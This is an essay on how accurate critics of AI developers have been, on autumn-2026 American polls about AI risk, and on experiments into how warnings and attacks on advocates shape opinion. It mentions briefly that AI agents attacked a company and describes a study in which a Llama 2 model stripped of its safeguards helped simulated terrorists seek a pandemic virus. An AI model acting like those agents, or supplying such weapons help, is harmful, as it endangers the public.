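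Toner and McCauley were right that developers can abandon a voluntary pledge when it becomes expensive, but it would be wrong to conclude that a developer would never give up time for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training after a serious accident, and in November Anthropic said it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies slowed down voluntarily under intense commercial pressure, though for weeks rather than months.

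### Warnings that did not hold up

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that graded developers on safety, published a post called *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He pointed out that Anthropic had not published the trust's full terms and that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented the trust as a real check on the company. Since then the trust has used its main power to appoint a majority of the board, so the title was mostly wrong if read as a prediction. But Stein-Perlman only said "maybe", and nobody has tested what would happen if the trust opposed the stockholders on something expensive.

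A warning about Meta relied on weaker evidence. In October 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and colleagues published an experiment with Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Participants pretended to be terrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The normal model usually refused to help, but a version without its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. The researchers concluded that releasing more capable models for anyone to download would enable more people to acquire biological weapons.

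Critics objected that the experiment had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show how much the model had added. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study that included one. Teams planned imaginary biological attacks with or without a language model, and experts found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of plans. RAND had also received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, so funding from the movement did not guarantee an alarming result. The study is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, and the forecast about future models may still prove right. But in 2023 the researchers had less evidence for it than their conclusion suggested.

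A third warning is hard to judge. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business, and Encode, Not For Private Gain and others campaigned against it. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The warnings may have contributed to that decision. A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards, and advocates can abuse this by claiming credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. In this case, OpenAI's published plan shows that the risk was real.

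### Whether the warnings created the companies

The most uncomfortable charge against the movement's judgement is that it helped create the AI race it had warned about, and the record supports this. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference where the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Jaan Tallinn, who began to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky, invested too. Musk then helped to start OpenAI, largely because he feared what Google would do with DeepMind, and Altman testified that the founders did not want any one person to control human-level AI. Later, OpenAI employees who thought the company was not careful enough left to found Anthropic.

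In 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI. He may have been teasing a critic, but he added that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

The usual reply is that somebody would have built these systems anyway. By 2012 neural networks were winning image recognition competitions, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models. Neither advance depended on people who feared extinction. The fear probably affected who led the industry and how soon large sums went into it, but nobody can measure by how much.

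If the charge is right, it is evidence that advocates are bad at foreseeing the effects of their own plans. That would matter when they propose new institutions or back one developer as the responsible choice.

### Reports against forecasts

Critics have been most accurate when they reported something specific. The directors' complaint about ChatGPT and the criticisms of the exit agreements and of Google's late safety report for Gemini were all correct in their central facts, though people still dispute what some of those facts mean. The forecasts had mixed results. The rumour about a dangerous discovery, which was a guess about other people's motives, was completely wrong.

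Eight cases are far too few to calculate how reliable critics are. Half of them concern OpenAI, which has had more leaks and lawsuits than its competitors, and Toner and McCauley made the criticisms in two. People also remember accusations that led to documents and apologies better than those that came to nothing, so a complete list would probably contain more failed criticisms.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Developer's reply | What emerged | Verdict |
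|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman was not candid with OpenAI's board (2023) | Directors' experience; Sutskever's memo | Altman says he is honest; the new board backed him | Sworn testimony from several former colleagues; the ChatGPT example conceded; some of the memo never checked | Partly confirmed |
| The board had seen a dangerous discovery (2023) | Press reports and rumour | The cause was a loss of trust | WilmerHale and Toner both contradicted it | Refuted |
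| OpenAI threatened leavers' shares to stop criticism (2024) | Accounts of former staff; exit papers | It never took any shares; Altman did not know | Signed documents containing the threat; OpenAI withdrew it | Confirmed |
| Google broke its safety commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Dates of release and publication | It was keeping its commitments; the release was experimental | Google said the UK institute received the model only after release | Partly confirmed |
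| OpenAI broke SB 53 (2026) | OpenAI's own framework | The safeguards were not required | OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous; no ruling | Unresolved |
| Voluntary safety promises will give way (2024) | Toner and McCauley's time at OpenAI | OpenAI's new directors rejected their account of events | Anthropic removed its promise to pause; developers still made short voluntary pauses | Partly confirmed |
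| Anthropic's trust may be powerless (2024) | Unpublished terms; stockholders' power to change them | The trust is a real check | The trust appointed a majority of the board | Refuted on appointments, otherwise unresolved |
| Releasing model weights will spread biological weapons (2023) | An experiment without a comparison group | Meta says openness makes AI safer | RAND found no significant effect with the models of the time | Unresolved, on overstated evidence |

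## What the dispute does to public opinion

If Forlini is right, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism partly to discredit the public's wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Opinion polls look like the obvious place to find out whether that worked, but polls about AI measure at least four different things:

- belief that AI is dangerous
- support for a slowdown
- trust in particular messengers, such as company heads or safety advocates
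- salience, or how much people care about AI compared with other issues

People's beliefs about AI risk, their support for slowing development, their trust in safety advocates and the issues they vote on can change separately. A voter may believe that AI could end humanity and want companies to slow down, yet distrust everyone who says so on television and vote on the price of food. An attack on a critic's character is mainly meant to reduce trust in that critic. It could do so without changing what anyone thinks about AI, and even if it fails, it could keep the subject in the news.

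### The autumn 2026 polls

At least six national polls asked Americans about AI between mid-September and October 2026. The most alarming figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

People can be somewhat concerned about something they consider unlikely, and pollsters who asked about the size of the risk got smaller numbers. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Roughly a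 third of Americans therefore seem to consider extinction a serious prospect, and many others are uneasy about it without expecting it.

Pollsters also asked about the pace of development in different ways. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that AP-NORC asked people what they thought of the current speed. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing down would be good or bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and offered four choices. El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Arabic news report, gives the results for all four.

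| Poll | When | Sample | Question, paraphrased | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First (The Blaze) | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Should AI development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Four days ending 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or no answer |
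| Quinnipiac (El Balad) | Published 30 September | US adults | What should companies do about powerful AI systems? | Stop until someone can evaluate their safety 30%, slow down for the same reason 47%, keep the pace 14%, speed up 5% |
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | Published by 8 October | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

In every poll, far more people wanted slower development than faster. The size of the majority depends on the options offered. When Quinnipiac let people choose between stopping and slowing down, only 30% chose to stop. When Politico's pollster offered a pause or business as usual, 48% chose the pause. Advocates of a pause who claim 77% by combining Quinnipiac's "stop" and "slow down" groups are counting many people who could have chosen to stop and didn't. Quinnipiac's wording also gave respondents a good reason to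 slow down, which makes it easier to agree. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, similarly concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

The argument about China persuades fewer people than its prominence in Washington might suggest. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. Many people still want both, since El Balad reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, but 69% also thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China.

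### Steady fears, rising attention

Most of the available comparisons show little change in public concern about AI after a summer in which AI agents attacked a company and an autumn in which researchers resigned in alarm. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports a January survey of 1,005 registered voters in which about 60% thought the use of AI was moving too fast, 30% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it too slow. AP-NORC's figures more than eight months later were slightly different. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is within the poll's margin of error.

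Public fears about AI are also older than the recent warnings. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,415 adults, 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. Later that year the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours restrictions on AI, commissioned a survey of 1,001 voters. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In August 2025, 67% of more than 4,400 adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI would have consequences beyond human control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*.

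Comparisons between these polls need to account for differences in wording. In May 2023, Quinnipiac asked 1,819 adults whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, and 54% said it would be a threat, as The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported. The 73% figure from 2026 comes from a question about concern over a possibility, and people who expect AI to help humanity on balance can share that concern. The 19-point difference therefore isn't necessarily a rise in the share of people who expect AI to threaten humanity.

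Public attention to AI has changed much more than public opinion of it. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, the Democratic data analyst David Shor wrote that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year. About 64% of voters in his data thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, close to the share who had told Reuters/Ipsos in 2023 that it could threaten civilisation. Even after that rise in salience, AI ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues Shor tracks, about level with crime. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

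Politicians can safely ignore a majority that cares more about 21 other issues. If AI keeps rising on Shor's list of issues, that majority could become hard to resist even if no one else comes to believe that AI is dangerous. Critics may therefore achieve more by getting AI into the news than by winning arguments about it, and their opponents may achieve more by keeping it out. An administration that posts slogans about doomers also gives them publicity.

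### Trust in the messengers

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% had no trust in them and another 29% did not trust them much, while 3% trusted them a lot. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% worried that the companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm. In a May CBS/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, large majorities thought companies were encouraging people to use AI to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and medicine or make people's tasks simpler (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

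Company heads were by then among the most prominent people calling for a slowdown. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of Americans wanted AI development to slow or stop, and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. These figures add up to 151%, so at least 51% must hold both views. A majority therefore wants roughly what Dario Amodei and Sam Altman asked for but doesn't trust people like them. An attack on Amodei's sincerity would probably not reduce support for a slowdown by much, since most people who want one already have little or no trust in company leaders.

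Distrust of AI companies has not led to much confidence in anyone else. Fox found in January that 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 1,001 voters split almost evenly in December 2025 over who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments and Congress. A voter can distrust AI companies and still choose them if the other options look just as bad. Quinnipiac may have avoided this problem by asking about independent safety standards, which 86% would require companies to meet even if that slowed development.

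None of the headline findings that autumn measured trust in safety advocates, outside evaluators or effective altruism by name, though a less prominent poll may have. Before the dispute, most people could only have guessed at an answer. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, estimated that about 7% of American adults had heard of the movement and that fewer than 3% could show they knew what it was. The administration's campaign has probably made the name better known. A pollster who now asked about effective altruism without explaining it would partly be measuring reactions to an unfamiliar phrase that people had last heard in an attack.

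Researchers also disagree about how much trust matters for policy. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. But they asked only whether AI requires regulation, and someone who trusts a company can accept some rules for it while opposing a ban on its main product.

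Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Their choices show how much each feature matters to them without asking them directly. Participants chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that did the reverse. Their preference for government control over self-regulation was about a quarter as large, and it held in the United States but not in every country. Their choices depended on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was, but not on whether they were politically left or right.

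### Republicans and Democrats

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, a reversal since 2023. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of 2020 Trump voters thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. In the October 2026 ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

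Republicans were less worried about AI than Democrats before the administration's campaign began, so the campaign did not create the gap. In December 2025, Fox found Democrats more likely than Republicans to want a slower pace, and in January 2026 it found them more likely to think AI was moving too fast. By then Trump had opposed restrictions on AI for most of a year, and many voters adjust their opinions to match those of their party's leader. The September attacks may have widened the gap, but nobody has published results by party for the same question asked just before and just after them.

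Republican voters are less hostile to safety advocates' aims than Republican officials are. Among people the Blaze classes as right-wing based on their 2024 vote, 44% supported a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, compared with 58% and 28% on the left. In each group, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS also found that views of AI did not closely follow party lines.

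Small differences between groups deserve some suspicion. Fox found voters over 65 more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among young people. The two pollsters asked different questions of different populations, though public opinion could also have changed that much in the eight months between the polls.

### Why the polls cannot judge the attacks

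The attacks came too close to other events for polls to isolate their effect. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Amodei's essay followed on the 12th. Politico's pollster began work the next day. Emil Michael went on Fox News on the 15th to link Amodei to effective altruism, CBS started interviewing on the 16th, and Reuters/Ipsos finished polling on the 20th. News of the White House memo broke on the 24th, six days before Quinnipiac published its poll.

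Suppose the resignations raised belief in the danger by six points and the attacks lowered it by five. Polls would show a rise of one point, within the margin of error, and each side could claim that the other had failed to persuade anyone. Polls could show the same result if neither had any effect. Even a larger rise would not show that the attacks had failed, because belief might have risen further without them.

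Pollsters could narrow this down by interviewing the same people several times and comparing those who had seen the attacks with those who had not. The two groups would still be hard to compare, because people who watch Michael on Fox News differ from people who don't in many other ways. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who sees the attacks.

### Whether warnings change minds

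The most dramatic recent result comes from a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on superintelligence he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event.

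Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 33% raised it and 7% lowered it. Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, by an average of 12 points. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

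This is weak evidence about the general public. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual, and this audience put the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. About 180 people attended, and half of them are missing from the results, including 40 who answered the first survey but not the second. The missing half would include anyone who left early because they found the talk silly. No control group heard a different talk, and respondents may have felt some pressure to give the answer the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Soares also had an interest in the result as speaker and co-author. The contrast between newcomers and experts is suggestive, but ten experts are too few to establish it.

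An experiment is more informative about ordinary people. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues paid Americans to answer questions before and after reading a packet of articles (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). One group's packet, which the researchers labelled "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. This group had 97 people after the researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension test.

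After reading, those 97 readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors, which work like the likelihood ratios used earlier for critics' accusations. The results for society were about 147,000 times as probable if readers' opinions had changed as if they had not, and the results for testing were about 37 times as probable. Bayes factors don't measure how large the changes were.

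The other results are more surprising. The articles did not clearly make readers more afraid that humans would lose control of AI, and readers assigned developers about as much responsibility for harm as before. A warning of catastrophe may therefore damage confidence in companies' safety tests without making people blame the companies more. Some of the change in confidence could come from the questions, because Hou and colleagues asked different ones about testing before and after the articles, always in the same order. The comparison also had no control text. The Harvard audience's particular enthusiasm does not affect it, but participants recruited online for paid studies are not typical Americans either.

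The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by writing that models "think", affects readers' opinions. The other 718 participants read articles with or without such language, and it made little or no difference. That is some reassurance for anyone who feared that phrases like Jack Clark's "mysterious creature" would persuade people by themselves, but one reading session cannot rule out a slower effect from hearing such phrases for years.

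### Whether extinction distracts from other harms

Researchers such as Timnit Gebru worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

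The polls of autumn 2026 fit that result, as warnings of extinction do not seem to have crowded out other fears. In the month after the loudest such warnings so far, the ABC poll found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing it on their own (33%).

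People can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but institutions often have to choose. A Senate committee that spends its only afternoon on rogue agents has no time left for biased hiring software, and a foundation can give each dollar only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people describe AI, draws this distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Gebru's complaint was largely about such institutions, so the experiments address only the part about ordinary readers.

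### What advocacy costs the advocate

None of these experiments varied who gave the warning, so they can't show how much a damaged reputation matters. Researchers have studied the effect of reputation more closely for scientists, especially climate scientists.

In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment with 1,235 Americans. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts attributed to him. In some posts he reported a finding or described the risks of climate change, and in others he urged action in general or recommended a particular policy. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants. Even the nuclear post did not reduce participants' trust in climate scientists as a group.

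In a follow-up the same year, Lindsey Beall and several of the same researchers replaced climate change with marijuana and severe weather. They again concluded that how much credibility people lose by advocating depends on how controversial the topic and the proposed solution are. If that holds for AI, METR should lose little credibility by asking companies to log incidents, while PauseAI risks more by asking them to stop training models. PauseAI's risk may be smaller than it seems to people in Washington, because many Americans want slower development.

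Taking a side in an election seems to damage trust much more. After the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, the economist Floyd Zhang showed the endorsement to a random selection of more than 4,000 Americans. Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less, were less willing to read its articles about COVID-19 vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters barely changed their opinion of the journal. Political groups that support AI safeguards now spend millions on candidates, and advocates whom voters associate with one party could similarly lose the trust of the other party's voters.

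These studies measure what happens when scientists speak out, but safety advocates have also faced attacks on their motives and conduct. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber studied something closer to that in 2016. They found that people gave less credence to a climate researcher's advice on saving energy after learning that the researcher used a lot of it at home. The researcher's position clearly resembles that of company heads who warn about AI while building it, but it is much less like that of a watchdog with one employee.

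In 2018 Ralph Barnes and colleagues tested how criticisms of the research and of the scientist affected people's belief in scientific claims. Personal attacks could reduce belief as much as attacks on the evidence. Alleging a conflict of interest reduced it about as much as alleging fraud, while attacks on a scientist's education or general sloppiness had little effect. If people respond similarly to attacks on AI critics, calling those critics paid agents of a rival will harm them more than calling them weird.

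These experimental findings apply only partly to disputes over AI. The scientists in the experiments were mostly invented, and participants knew nothing about them beyond what the researchers supplied. Many Americans already have an opinion of Musk or Altman, and people who have heard of PauseAI know from its name what it wants. Scientists also start with more public trust than most campaigners, so they have more to lose. In a real dispute, the critic can reply, friends and opponents join in, and the audience may hear the accusation dozens of times. Repetition might strengthen an attack, or people might get tired of it.

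An experiment on AI critics themselves would not be difficult to run. Researchers could show everyone the same accusation about the Hugging Face attack and randomly vary whether it came from a former OpenAI employee, a group with effective altruist donors, a rival company or a government inspector. Half the participants assigned to each source would also see OpenAI's own record of what its responders had advised. They would all then be asked separately whether the accusation was true, whether the critic was trustworthy, whether AI should slow down and how much they cared. Logically, the critic's identity should matter much less to people who have seen the record. Barnes's results suggest that many of them would still discount the accusation because of who made it.
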